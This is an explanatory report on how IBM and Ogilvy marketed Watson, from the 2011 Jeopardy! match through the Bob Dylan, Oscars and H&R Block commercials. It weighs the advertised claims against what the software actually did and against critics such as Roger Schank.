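# IBM Watson's advertising and public image, from Jeopardy! and Bob Dylan onward

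## How IBM turned a quiz-show computer into a brand

Watson was a question-answering computer that IBM built to play the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In February 2011 it beat the two most successful players in the show's history. IBM then put the Watson name on dozens of other products, and its advertising agency, Ogilvy, made commercials in which a talking Watson chatted with Bob Dylan and Serena Williams. For many people Watson "became synonymous with A.I.", according to The New York Times' *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (2023).

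David Ferrucci, a computer scientist at IBM, led the researchers who built the Watson computer. Watson's character was largely the work of Ogilvy, which by its own account had been IBM's agency since 1994 (Ogilvy, 2024).

### How the machine answered a clue

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants race to buzz in and name the thing a clue describes, phrasing the response as a question. A right response earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses it, so a good player needs to know when not to answer. A computer therefore had to produce both an answer and a reliable estimate of the chance that the answer was right. The target, according to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), was to attempt about 70 percent of clues and get more than 80 percent of those right, in three seconds or less. After four weeks of adaptation, IBM's existing question-answering system got 13 percent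 of a sample of 500 clues right, and even on the few clues where it was most confident, it was wrong more often than not.

The team's solution was DeepQA, a software design that combined more than 100 techniques for analyzing language and evaluating evidence. None of the techniques was reliable alone, and the system learned from old clues how much weight to give each one. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the method with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

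DeepQA began by parsing the sentence. It looked for a word that indicated the type of answer and for the part of the clue that the answer should replace. Here "he" is both, and replacing it with a man's name turns the clue into a claim that documents can support or contradict.

Watson then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. It had no access to the web during play. The search produced several hundred possible answers, most of them bad. The researchers wanted a long list because a right answer missed at this stage could not be recovered later. In their tests, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of questions. A quick filter that used little computing power then cut the list to roughly 100.

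DeepQA added each remaining candidate to the words of the clue and searched again. One search returned the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs graded such evidence. One counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, giving extra weight to rare words. Another looked for the longest matching stretch of text, such as the date. Neither could distinguish Nixon from Ford, because both names appear in the same sentence. A third program compared grammatical structure to determine who pardoned whom. Nixon scored higher on this measure because the clue asks for the person who received the pardon.

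Other scorers checked dates, geography or the reliability of the source. On a clue about the country with which Chile shares its longest land border, plain search scores favored Bolivia, because a border dispute had put Bolivia and Chile in the news together, but the geographical evidence pointed to Argentina, the correct answer.

At the end, DeepQA merged different names for the same answer ("Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe") and combined all the scores into a single confidence figure, an estimate of the probability that the answer was right. A statistical model trained on questions with known answers weighted the scores according to the type of clue. In *The programmer's dilemma*, the journalist Stephen Baker, who spent a year with the team, gives the example of a program that rearranged letters, which was the most trusted source for an anagram but produced gibberish for nearly everything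 else. If the confidence figure cleared a threshold, Watson pressed the buzzer. A higher threshold meant fewer attempts and fewer mistakes. By 2010 the system was getting about 85 percent of its answers right when it attempted 70 percent of the clues.

### The match and the character

The final round of the match took place on January 14, 2011, at IBM's research laboratory in New York State, as Ferrucci (2013) recalls, and the three programs aired a month later. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. In a famous mistake, it responded "What is Toronto?????" to a clue in the category "US Cities". According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, the five question marks signaled low confidence. Watson had to respond anyway because this was a final clue, which every player must answer.

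Watson could not hear. It received the clues as text, and the show's host, Alex Trebek, told viewers so. The point was still easy to miss. Morgan (2011), who covered IBM's computers for a trade newsletter, admits in *Humans Fight, But Watson's Chips Beat Quiz Champs* to leaving a 2009 interview with Ferrucci believing that "natural language" included speech.

Ogilvy worried that people might dislike what they saw. "Instinctively, no one wants a computer to beat a human at anything," Ogilvy & Mather (2011) wrote when it entered the campaign for a prize at Cannes, the advertising industry's annual festival. The agency expected viewers to think of HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or Skynet, the network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. It tried to counter this by making people feel for the computer, showing how hard human tasks are for it.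 Ogilvy (2012) summed up the idea as "Make Humanity The Winner" in a further entry.

The machine's name was part of its character. It was called "Blue J" in the laboratory, but IBM introduced it to the public as Watson, after Thomas J. Watson, the company's first chief executive.

Work on the voice that would deliver DeepQA's chosen answers started in 2009 and took 18 months. According to Gulf News' *Creating a computer voice that people like*, a reprint of a New York Times article, IBM gave the job to six linguists, engineers and marketers. The researchers interviewed 25 voice actors, picked one and altered the sound of that actor's voice. One experiment made Watson sound like a child, and almost everybody hated it. They settled on a slow, steady and "pleasant" voice that was slightly peppy but clearly a computer's, and they avoided making it sound like HAL. They also spent more than a year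 building a database of pronunciations so that Watson would not mispronounce phrases such as *sotto voce* or *carpe diem*.

Ogilvy also made 22 films about the IBM team and its "highs" and "lows", and branded videos filled a fifth of the three broadcasts. The researchers were the heroes of the films, so the humanity in the slogan was literal.

A screen showing an animated globe stood on stage between the two men. The artist Joshua Davis designed this avatar, and Automata Studios built it. FlowingData reported at the time that it had 27 states, depending on factors such as the type of question and Watson's confidence. Gilbert, an art director on the project, counts 36 in *IBM Watson*, though the two sources may only be counting different things. After a correct response, a swarm of particles rose to the top of the globe and turned green; after a wrong one, it sank and turned orange. Forty-two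 threads circled the globe, a joking reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A separate panel showed Watson's three best answers, each with its confidence score.

The panel gave viewers real information, and the globe did so in part, since it ran on live data from DeepQA. Ogilvy wrote in 2012 that the avatar was meant to offer a view of Watson's confidence "and perhaps even its emotions", but DeepQA had no emotions to display. Gilbert acknowledges "the illusion that the avatar itself was the computer" while the servers stood in another room. VICE's *Designing the Face of Watson* would have preferred to see the ten server racks lined up on stage, to keep things "honest".

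### What Ogilvy reported, and what critics saw

Ogilvy reports strong results for the campaign. In its 2011 entry, it says that 70 percent of the US population knew of the match and that traffic to IBM's website rose by 556 percent during the month. In its 2012 entry, for an effectiveness prize, it adds 10,000 press articles and 5,700 television features. In both entries, it values the earned media (coverage IBM did not pay for) at $50 million. In the 2012 entry, it also credits the campaign with more than $250 million in sales of existing hardware, software and services, and claims a return of 23 times the investment.

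Ogilvy wrote these entries to win prizes, which is a reason to treat the numbers with some care. The wide coverage is easy to believe, because a computer had just beaten two champions on national television. The sales figure is harder to interpret. If the return is sales divided by cost, the campaign cost about $11 million, and Ogilvy credited it with every dollar of those sales. Ogilvy itself said the sales "aren't even of Watson". They were of servers that used IBM's latest processors, which gave customers a reason to buy them regardless of the quiz show.

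The agency also reported that 40 percent of those who knew of the match thought better of IBM afterward, and 1 percent thought worse. The agency took this as proof that it had kept comparisons with HAL and Skynet to a minimum. However, the result concerns IBM's reputation, and people can admire the company more while fearing computers as much as before.

Some viewers saw the programs as a long commercial. Morgan called the match the "biggest infomercial for Power Systems", IBM's line of servers, that the company could wish for, and noted that IBM had moved Watson from supercomputer hardware to midrange machines from that line the year before. Discover's *I'll Take Corporate Stiffs on Cheesy Sets for 200* (2011) praised the technical achievement but complained of a "three-episode-long infomercial" in which Trebek recited the server's model number. In its 2012 entry, Ogilvy listed promoting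 the hardware among the campaign's aims and boasted of a turnaround in Power sales.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who also worked for Microsoft, made a more serious complaint in MIT Technology Review's *It's Not a Game* (2011). He argued that the name and the voice had presented Watson "as an entity instead of a technology". On this argument, people who think of a machine as "he" rather than "it" give it the benefit of the doubt instead of comparing it with other tools, and the show offered no such comparison. Lanier pointed to a test by the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who typed *Jeopardy!* clues into ordinary search engines and found that the first document returned often contained the answer.

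That test proves less than it may seem to, as Lanier partly conceded. Finding a page that contains the answer is much easier than picking out the answer and knowing whether to bet on it. Ferrucci's team had tried a system based on text search alone, and its confidence scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. But the objection to the staging does not depend on how good DeepQA was. The researchers themselves did not claim to have built a mind. "The goal is not to model the human brain," Ferrucci said. Interviewed by Cook in *Watson, the Computer Jeopardy! Champion, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Baker called any parallels between Watson and the brain "superficial" and the product of chance. Baker said Watson could easily find the fact that water freezes at zero degrees centigrade but could draw no conclusions from it.

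### Cognitive computing

IBM soon began using the word "cognitive" in its marketing. By June 2013 a full-page newspaper advertisement, quoted in ArnoldIT's *What I Learned about IBM Watson from an Ad* (2013), was describing Watson as "an advanced cognitive system". The same year John Kelly, the head of IBM Research, and the writer Steve Hamm published *Smart Machines*, in which Kelly's preface announces "the era of cognitive computing". IBM used the term for systems that it said could understand, reason and learn.

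IBM presented cognitive computing as the third era in the history of computing. In the first, the tabulating era, machines used punch cards to count things. In the programmable era, computers followed instructions that people had written. Cognitive systems would be able to work with "unstructured" material such as ordinary prose, images and video. Jordan Bitterman, marketing chief of an IBM subsidiary, went further, telling Knowledge at Wharton that cognitive computing is "where computers program themselves", with some help from people.

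DBTA's *Watson Platform Expands with New APIs, Technologies and Tools* gave the shortest version of this ambitious claim about Watson: "it isn't programmed, it learns." The 2011 machine did learn, in that it adjusted the weights of its scoring programs by working through thousands of old clues. But it also ran on about a million lines of code, by Morgan's count, that programmers had written in the usual way.

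The new term also let IBM avoid the phrase "artificial intelligence". CRA's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an article from IBM Research, complained that Hollywood had "co-opted" the older phrase. GBH's *What Machines Can Learn From People And We Can Learn From Them* (2015) introduced the IBM executive in charge of Watson's development by describing the work as cognitive systems and adding, "don't call it artificial intelligence". Bitterman preferred "augmented intelligence", and granted that this might sound like marketing spin. Ogilvy had tried to steer viewers away from HAL with a friendly globe, and IBM's vocabulary now served much the same purpose (a 2016 campaign would address the fear of AI directly). But "cognitive" also suggests a likeness to human thought, which Ferrucci had been careful to disclaim.

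Meanwhile, what IBM called Watson was changing. IBM set up a separate business, the Watson Group, in January 2014. The original system had offered outside developers a single API, an interface that let their programs send it questions. InformationWeek's *IBM Watson* reported that there were eight by October 2014, with 50 more promised. A year later, Hamm (2015), in *The Rise of Cognitive Business*, counted 28 "cognitive services" on IBM's cloud and called each "a different mode of thinking". Velten (2015), in *Creating Moments That Matter*, a set of slides by IBM's marketing director for Europe, listed dozens of current and planned services, including language translation, face detection, a "Tone Analyzer" and a tool that drew up personality profiles. Medical products also carried the Watson name.

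Customers could buy these services separately, and most had little to do with answering trivia questions, but they shared a logo. According to the IBM designer Abbink, turning the *Jeopardy!* avatar into that logo was one of the first jobs in building the wider brand.

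## What the Bob Dylan commercial claimed and what the software had done

IBM's commercials of October 2015 presented the separate products that shared the Watson logo as one character with one voice. The best known is a 30-second conversation between Watson and Bob Dylan, which IBM first showed during *Monday Night Football*, as Walsh reported in *Tangled up in Big Blue* (2015). Ogilvy explained in its entry for the Cannes Lions festival (2016) that it chose football to reach business decision makers, who watch sports at night.

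Dylan sits down in front of a laptop. Watson tells him that it has read all his lyrics to improve its language skills, and that it can read 800 million pages per second. Dylan says that is fast. Watson says it has found that his major themes are that "time passes and love fades", and Dylan says that sounds about right. When Watson adds that it has never known love, he suggests they write a song together. Watson replies that it can sing and sings a few bars of "do-be-bop". Dylan then picks up his guitar and leaves. Aleteia's transcript (2015) gives the closing caption as "IBM Watson thinks with us to outthink the limits of creativity."

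In a companion spot, Watson and Ken Jennings catch up on the years since their match. Jennings has written books and gone on a speaking tour, and Watson has learned Japanese, according to MediaPost's *Resistance Is Futile*. The joke depends on the idea that the *Jeopardy!* machine had kept studying since 2011, but IBM had given its name to other products. A third spot from the launch featured a young cancer survivor.

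### The analysis of the lyrics

IBM spokeswoman Laurie Friedman told Walsh that the company's data scientists had applied Watson to 320 of Dylan's songs to "distill the trends Watson mentions in the spot". They used personality analysis, a tone analyzer and keyword extraction.

The first was presumably the service that IBM sold as Personality Insights. It analyzes a person's writing, such as emails, tweets or forum posts, and produces what IBM describes as a portrait of the writer's "needs", "values" and Big Five traits, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The scores are given as percentiles (Laravel News, 2016). The method relies on research that links word choice to character. Michigan Public (2015) gave the example of suicidal poets, who use "me" and "my" more often than other poets do.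 According to *Inferring Big Five Personality Factors using Text Analysis*, a thesis that compared Watson's service and two others with ordinary questionnaires, nobody had seriously tested the validity of such services. Song lyrics are also awkward input for them, because a songwriter often speaks as somebody else.

The Tone Analyzer was still experimental when Smithsonian magazine's *IBM’s Tone Analyzer Could Save You From Sending That Awkward Email* described it, two months before the Dylan commercial aired. The program scored pasted text for emotion (cheerful, angry or negative), social traits such as agreeableness, and style (analytic, confident or tentative). It also marked the words behind each score and offered synonyms. The magazine's reporter tried it on a furious email from a stranger. The program did not flag "stupidity" or "idiot", and it scored the message high for agreeableness.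 In a note from the reporter's husband, it flagged the "missing" in "I'm missing you" as negative.

Keyword extraction is the simplest of the three. IBM had acquired AlchemyAPI earlier in 2015 and made its technology a core part of the Watson services, so the tool was probably AlchemyAPI's. Apache UIMA's *AlchemyAPI Annotator Documentation* says it accepted plain text or a web page, and sample output on RubyDoc.info shows that it returned a list of phrases, each with a relevance score. IBM's *Keyword extraction and ranking* specifies that a later Watson keyword tool returns noun phrases.

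None of these tools returns a sentence about what a body of work means. "Love" and "time" could easily have come near the top of a keyword list, and the tone scores could have leaned negative, but someone, most likely one of the data scientists or a copywriter, had to turn the words and scores into the statement "love fades." IBM did not publish the output, so it is impossible to say how much interpretation this took.

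No published account goes through the rest of the conversation line by line, but people must have written it, because the three tools could not chat, joke about love or sing. ScriptPhD's *Selling Science Smartly* (2016), an admiring review of the campaign, mentions that IBM had taken the unusual step of hiring screenwriters for its marketing team. Ogilvy told the Cannes jury only that the ads were "informed by" data. ScriptPhD also praised the campaign for following the screenwriter's rule "show, don't tell", but in the Dylan spot Watson spends much of its time describing what it can do, and viewers never see the software at work.

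The commercial presents Dylan's reply, "that sounds about right", as an expert's confirmation of Watson's analysis, but if the line was scripted, it confirms nothing. Ultimate Classic Rock's *Bob Dylan Talks to Computer in a New IBM Watson Commercial* called the reply perhaps the closest he had come in years to discussing his lyrics in public. Wiener (2015), in *Time, Like Gas, Passes; Love, Like Stardom, Fades*, a column in a trade newsletter, assumed that both parties "were kidding".

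Ogilvy reported a different finding to the Cannes jury in another entry in the Cannes Lions (2016) archive. The agency wrote that it had fed in more than 300 songs and learned that Dylan's persona "has grown more rebellious as he's grown older", which it called a surprise given his reputation as a young rebel. This finding doesn't contradict the one in the commercial, since it concerns personality rather than themes. It also looks more like something IBM's software could produce, because Personality Insights scored character traits and the team could have compared the scores of early and late songs. Ogilvy did not say how it measured rebelliousness. Although the agency had a result it found surprising, it put a line on television that many listeners could have supplied themselves. Open Culture remarked drily that the commercial's conclusion had surely "never dawned on casual or ardent fans".

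Later spots with Stephen King and Serena Williams were made the same way. For King, Ogilvy wrote, the team fed in his autobiographical works and found that a need for emotional connection drives him. This again resembles the output of the personality service, which scores "needs". The agency thought the finding put *The Shining* in a new light, as a story about a family coping with alcoholism, although the novel is open about the drinking. For Williams, the team used tennis statistics and found that she was more likely than her competitors to try for an ace under pressure. This kind of finding can be checked, but a statistician could get it by counting serves, without a machine that understands language.

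### 800 million pages per second

IBM does not seem to have published any basis for the speed claimed in the commercial, but its published figures for the 2011 machine allow a rough check. IBM's white paper *Watson* (2011) puts the stored library at about 200 million pages, the equivalent of a million books. The machine took one to six seconds to answer a question.

By this report's calculation, at 800 million pages per second Watson would read its whole library in a quarter of a second. It could have read the library between four and 24 times in the time it took to answer one *Jeopardy!* clue. DeepQA instead searched a library that IBM had processed in advance and scored only the passages it found. On a single processor, that work took two hours for one question.

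The number is not absurd, however, as a measure of how fast data can move inside a computer. IBM wrote that the POWER7 chip had 500 gigabytes of "on-chip communications bandwidth", meaning the amount of data that could pass between parts of the chip each second. Computerwoche estimated that a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, holds 220 million pages of text. At that rate, 800 million pages come to about 3.6 terabytes, roughly what seven such chips could move in a second. According to IBM, Watson had 90 servers with four chips each, and the combined bandwidth of those 360 chips was about 50 times what the commercial's figure requires.

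Since 2011, journalists had been confusing moving text with reading it. The encyclopedia article *Watson (computer)* cites the science writer John Rennie for the claim that Watson could process 500 gigabytes, "the equivalent of a million books", per second. Gaidos's *Watson a game-changer for science* gives a much higher figure, "trillions of pages" per second. Rennie's 500 gigabytes per second matches the bandwidth of one chip, and each of Watson's servers held four. By IBM's conversion, a million books is 200 million pages, and the commercial's figure of 800 million pages per second is exactly four times that. Someone may have multiplied 200 million by the number of chips, though the match could also be a coincidence.

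These figures are for the machine that played *Jeopardy!*. The 2015 services ran on different hardware in IBM's cloud, and the white paper's figures don't measure their speed. The job also didn't require speed. At two pages per song, 320 songs make 640 pages, which would take less than a millionth of a second at the advertised rate.

### "Understand, reason and learn"

The campaign around the commercial made the broadest claim, that cognitive systems such as Watson "understand, reason and learn". Analysts had objected to such language before. In 2013 Forrester's *Make no mistake* argued that Watson gave only the illusion of cognitive computing, and Pipeline quotes Tom Austin of the research firm Gartner calling the word "cognitive" "marketing malarkey".

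The angriest response came from Roger Schank, who had worked on getting computers to understand language for most of five decades. According to *Artificial Intelligence Just Lost a Leader* (2023), a notice of his death, he became a professor of computer science and psychology at Yale in 1974 and later ran its AI project. He had also used IBM's favorite adjective, "cognitive," long before the Watson ads, founding a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981 and publishing a book called *The Cognitive Computer* in 1984. In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015), a November post on his blog, Education Outrage, he wrote, "I will say it clearly: Watson is a fraud." He allowed that software that "crunches" words might be useful to some people, but his charge was against the ads.

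Schank argued that anyone who remembers the 1960s would call Dylan a protest singer, and that nobody would say his main theme was love fading. A program that counts words cannot detect the protest because it is not in the words. "The Times They Are a-Changin'" mentions neither Vietnam nor civil rights, but listeners know what the song is about because they know what was happening when Dylan wrote it. Schank compared this to hearing that a friend has been buying a lot of sleeping pills, which people understand as a warning of suicide although nobody has used the word.

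He then turned to "reason", which he thought required goals, plans, an understanding of what other people believe, and past experience to draw on. He added that a point of view also helps, and asked what Watson's view of ISIS was. Watson had none of these, so Schank concluded that it was not reasoning.

In *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI* (Education Outrage, January 2016), Schank criticized a commercial in which Watson chats with a schoolteacher. Watson says it has read that teaching is the hardest job in the world. Schank asked how it picked that sentence out of everything it had read about teachers, and whether it could tell that the remark might sound condescending. He conceded that Watson could probably give more math problems to a pupil who had got some wrong, but he blamed the grander promises on "the people who wrote the commercial".

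The evidence about the software of 2015 mostly supports Schank. The Smithsonian reporter had found that it missed context in the way he described, and Rama Akkiraju, who led the team behind the Tone Analyzer, told the magazine that sarcasm, humor and innuendo were still a "tough challenge" for the whole field. Eight months later IBM released a spot with the actor Ken Watanabe. In it, according to iSpot.tv's summary, *IBM Watson TV Spot, 'Ken Watanabe + IBM Watson On Communication'* (2016), Watson says that it understands nuance, context and idiom in seven languages.

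Schank was careless about the 2011 machine, however. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) wrote that "Watson depends on Google", but it played without any connection to the web. He also described its method as keyword search, which leaves out the programs that compared grammar, dates and geography. His definition of reasoning is also demanding. In the same essay he described a program of his own that finds the right story to tell at the right moment. He readily admitted that it "doesn't know what it is saying" but still called it AI, and his objection was to the verbs IBM chose.

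IBM's case for those verbs came mainly from Ann Rubin, its vice president of branded content. She told Adweek that this was "more than an advertising campaign" and described it as a point of view that ran through everything IBM did. In the passage of the interview that Schank quoted, she said people needed help to understand the new world of cognitive computing. She defended "outthink" on the fairly narrow ground that Watson could outdo human brains where there was too much data for people to find the connections. That is defensible, since computers have long been better than people at searching large collections. But she also promised that customers could "outthink cancer, outthink risk, outthink doubt". IBM likewise qualified "think" in the launch text that Open Culture reprinted, writing that anything digital could become cognitive and, "in a sense, be able to 'think'". The caption of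 the Dylan spot uses the word without "in a sense" or the quotation marks.

FinTech Futures' *Cognitive computing is not cognitive at all* reprinted Schank's post, and the economist Gary Smith repeated its argument about Dylan in an interview for Mind Matters' *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a "fraud"*. The interviewer remembered the advertised speed as "50 billion pages a second, or whatever it is". Schank reissued the post in February 2021, as Eponymous Pickle's *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (2021) noted, after news that IBM was retreating from Watson in health care.

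A reply titled "Loose Lips Sink AI Ships" appeared within weeks. It opened with the sentence "Cognitive computing is not an IBM fraud", according to Arnold (2021), who summarized it with some mockery in *AI Suffers the Slings and Arrow of Outrageous Marketing*. The reply disputed a critic of the "outthink" claim, evidently Schank. It cited the use of AI in Covid research and the rapid improvement of computer reasoning, while granting that neural networks are "clever, not intelligent". This is a reasonable defense of AI research, but it does little to defend the 2015 commercial, because Schank had not denied that AI could be useful, and progress made by 2021 cannot make an earlier advertisement accurate.

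"Fraud" is also a legal term, but no court, regulator or industry body appears to have ruled on the Watson commercials. IBM had used industry review itself. In 2013, after IBM complained about its rival Oracle, a panel of the advertising industry's own review board found that Oracle had been right to drop ads claiming its machines ran "20x faster" (BBB National Programs, 2013). In another case about Oracle's speed claims, BBB National Programs cautioned that such claims need evidence even when made in a contest announcement. A competitor could have asked IBM to support the figure of "800 million pages per second" because it is specific, though an advertiser might answer that nobody buys a computer because of a scripted conversation with Bob Dylan. The same industry body now holds AI products to the ordinary rules on truth in advertising, according to Mon's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It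 Still Have to Be True*.

### A second computer analysis of Dylan

Ten years after the commercial, an economist at Imperial College London repeated the exercise with a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In *On Bob Dylan*, Garg (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high the lyrics of Dylan's studio albums from 1962 to 2012. For each song, the model listed pairs of ideas that the lyrics connect, such as "ladder" and "stars", and marked each connection as literal or metaphorical. Garg then joined the pairs into a network and looked for the ideas with the most connections. Garg also sorted the ideas into nine themes and traced how common each theme was from year to year.

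"Love" was among the most connected ideas in the songs up to 1986, along with "you", "man", "God" and "death". After that, "departure" and "money" became prominent. Protest and politics peaked in the early to mid-1960s and then fell steeply.

Watson's line was less silly than Schank thought, because love is one of Dylan's central subjects and protest dominated only a few years of his long career. But this does not vindicate the product IBM was selling in 2015. Garg used a different technology and found that love is central, not that it fades. A plain word count, which is more or less what Schank accused Watson of doing, could also have turned up "love".

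The study poses more of a problem for Schank's general view of machines. He had argued that software could not get from the words of a song to what it was about. Garg's model classified 5,646 connections as metaphorical and 3,306 as literal, and its results identified the protest years as well as the religious songs of the late 1970s and early 1980s. But the model received the title, album and year of every song, and it had very probably learned from a great deal of writing about Dylan, so some of what it found may be what critics had already said. Garg also acknowledges that the results depend on the model's interpretations. Even so, what people have said about Dylan and his times is background knowledge of the kind Schank had said a computer would need and Watson lacked. An analysis of lyrics cannot test his other conditions, such as having goals and a point of view.

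Schank ended his 2015 post by predicting that "AI winter is coming soon." An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall after too many broken promises, as happened in the 1980s. Investment in AI instead grew enormously, and the systems that attracted it learn from statistical patterns in text, the approach Schank had dismissed as counting words. By March 2026, Fortune's *Cognitive Computing* page was carrying a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "we've achieved AGI", or artificial general intelligence, along with the caution that no one can agree on what the term means.

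## The Oscars and Super Bowl commercials, and the results the agency reported

The Dylan commercial promoted Watson, but in February 2016 IBM and Ogilvy ran a more ambitious campaign meant to change how people saw AI. They bought time during the Academy Awards and used it to make fun of Hollywood's evil robots.

### The fear that Ogilvy set out to answer

In a summary on the website of Effie, an organization that gives prizes for effective advertising, Ogilvy wrote that it had an unusual problem because one in three people thought the product "could spell the end of the human race."

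The summary names no survey as the source of its "1 in 3" figure. The closest match is a British Science Association survey released in March 2016, in which 36 percent of the British public saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Ogilvy's wording, however, comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". YouGov asked Americans about that prediction the same month, and 27 percent thought AI probably would bring about the end of humanity, while 50 percent thought it probably would not, according to *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead*. Either survey's figure could have been rounded to "1 in 3". The British survey came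 out after the Oscars, so if Ogilvy used that figure, it added it afterward.

Both surveys asked about AI in general, and Hawking was talking about machines that did not yet exist, so "your product" is a stretch. How fearful people appear also depends on the question. Many would agree that AI was a threat if a pollster suggested it, but few put it near the top of their own list. When Britons could name up to three likely causes of human extinction in 2016, only 5 percent chose robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

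### Robots in group therapy

Ogilvy described its strategy in a Cannes Lions award entry, *Watson Rewrites Hollywood* (2016). The agency planned to advertise during the Oscars, which it called the "eye of the storm", because "our fiercest critics" worked in Hollywood. It would hire well-known science fiction figures and "push the absurdity of world domination by A.I." until nobody could believe in it. The agency said it wanted to replace misinformation with a more accurate sense of what AI does.

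In the main spot, *Coping with Humans*, Carrie Fisher of *Star Wars* plays a therapist who runs a support group for robots that feel people no longer appreciate them. One robot, voiced by Steve Buscemi, introduces itself as "a sinister, world-conquering, artificially intelligent robot", and Fisher tells the group, "I can hear you hurting," a news report on MacSurfer says. Another robot only wants to dust. Watson then joins the group and talks about helping people, and the others short-circuit in shock, according to AppleMagazine's *Carrie Fisher, Ridley Scott Star in New Ads for IBM’s Watson*. The full version ran for 90 seconds online, and Adweek reported that the broadcast would carry a 30-second cut.

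IBM also posted ten short films of individual therapy sessions that used the robots' failings to advertise Watson's features. According to Activative, which covers sponsorship marketing, Sinister Bot regrets that it cannot use sign language, which hints at the language skills IBM claimed for Watson. Gadget Bot's knowledge of geography dates from before Google Maps.

Four of the robots had Twitter accounts and commented on the ceremony live. Ogilvy wanted them to twist every Oscar moment into a conspiracy to dominate humanity. Watson's own account invited people to run the winning screenplay through the Tone Analyzer, which had rated a furious email as agreeable a few months earlier.

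The second spot returned to the format of the Dylan commercial. Ridley Scott, who directed *Alien* and *Blade Runner*, talks with Watson about science fiction and the ethics of AI. Watson says it is working with people every day "to find real solutions to real problems." Scott replies, "That's good work. Certainly better than world domination."

### Correction or ridicule

IBM presented the campaign as a correction to Hollywood's portrayal of AI. Ann Rubin of IBM told reporters that science-fiction films show AI through "the creative lens of Hollywood" and that "what's real is what Watson is doing". ScriptPhD called the campaign's focus on people an "important antidote to Hollywood-induced fears of robotic takeover". Emerj's *IBM's Watson is More than Hollywood Hype, Despite Oscars Cameo* (2016) described the campaign more neutrally as an effort to rebrand AI and make it seem more approachable.

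IBM was right that Watson was not a threat to humanity, since its services in 2016 analyzed text and answered questions. The campaign also sent viewers to a site where they could try some of these services, which would have taught them more than any commercial. But the commercials replaced the fiction of menacing robots like Sinister Bot with the fiction of a Watson that could take part in a group conversation, which no Watson product could do.

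Other reviewers were less convinced. GeekTyrant's *Carrie Fisher Leads a Support Group for Robots in "Coping With Humans"* introduced Watson as the anti-Skynet, "or at least that's what they want us to believe." The Mary Sue's *Carrie Fisher Leads a Robot Support Group for IBM* (2016) complained that the other robots, who were there to make Watson look benevolent, made it look like "a know-it-all" instead.

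A more serious objection is that the campaign ridiculed a reasonable worry to help a company sell a product. None of these reviewers went that far, but Ogilvy's entry gives grounds for the objection by treating fear of AI as a publicity problem that Hollywood had created. Hawking also voiced this fear, and his warning was about the distant future, when computers might overtake human intelligence. The fact that a text-analysis service was harmless in 2016 is no evidence about that. Lord Willetts, the chair of the British Science Association, drew a different lesson from the association's survey. In Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity*, he said "the public's fears need to be listened to". Michael Szollosy, the Sheffield researcher who wrote Robohub's article, also argued that such anxieties should not be ignored, though neither man was talking about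 IBM.

Ogilvy did plan the Scott spot as an invitation to "a serious conversation about A.I.", but the ad lasted half a minute and included a joke about world domination, which left little room for one. The survey also found that 46 percent of the British public opposed giving robots or AI a personality, which was awkward for Ogilvy's approach of giving Watson one.

The agency reported to Cannes that traffic to Watson's website rose by 263 percent, time spent there rose by 200 percent, and 86 percent of the sentiment on social media was positive. It also listed gains in followers on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. These numbers suggest that people noticed the campaign and that many enjoyed it, but none of them measures whether anybody became less afraid of AI, which was the campaign's aim.

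### Whose Super Bowl commercial it was

A year later Watson appeared in a 60-second commercial during the Super Bowl, the most expensive advertising slot on American television. The actor Jon Hamm opens by calling it "one of the most powerful tools our species has created." He says it helps doctors fight disease, predicts global weather patterns and improves education, then adds, "now, we unleash it on your taxes."

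The Minneapolis agency Fallon created the commercial for H&R Block, a chain of tax-preparation offices, though some accounts, including one by InsideHook, say that IBM made it. Oster, in *Jon Hamm Introduces H&R Block’s ‘Future’ in Super Bowl Spot from Fallon*, judged that it managed the considerable task of making a tax-preparation ad "somewhat interesting". H&R Block (2017) announced that the commercial, its first for a Super Bowl since 2009, would run in the first quarter of the game on February 5.

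IBM does not appear to have bought Super Bowl time for Watson itself. Ogilvy's list of where the earlier spots ran includes regular-season football, the playoffs and daytime news, but not the Super Bowl.

H&R Block had good reason to spend the money, because in the 2016 tax season it had lost almost 6 percent of its office customers while filings through TurboTax, a rival do-it-yourself program, rose 12 percent. In AdExchanger's *H&R Block CMO On Broadcast TV, Watson And Which Metrics Matter Most*, Kathy Collins, the company's marketing chief, said that the chief executive, Bill Cobb, and the head of advertising were meeting with their ad agency when "this whole idea of artificial intelligence came up". The company then called IBM. Cobb nevertheless insisted that the plan was more than advertising. "This is not a promotion," he told Vanian (2017), in *H&R Block Is Enlisting IBM’s Watson To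 Help With Your Taxes*. "Watson is not cheap." The company had also bought 70,000 monitors.

### What Watson did in the tax offices

According to InvestmentNews' *This robot wants to change how you do your taxes* (2017), each customer sat in front of a monitor that showed more than a dozen topics, such as homeownership, charity and investments. The tax preparer asked about the past year and typed notes, and Watson analyzed the notes and lit up the topics that seemed relevant. For example, "Farm" lit up if the customer had bought a cow, and "Education" lit up if they mentioned tuition payments.

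The preparer still entered the tax forms by hand and decided which credits and deductions applied. If the customer did not qualify for an education credit, the light went off. H&R Block's ordinary office software prepared the return. Ed Harbour, the IBM vice president in charge of deploying Watson for customers, compared the result to "yellow stickies on a wall".

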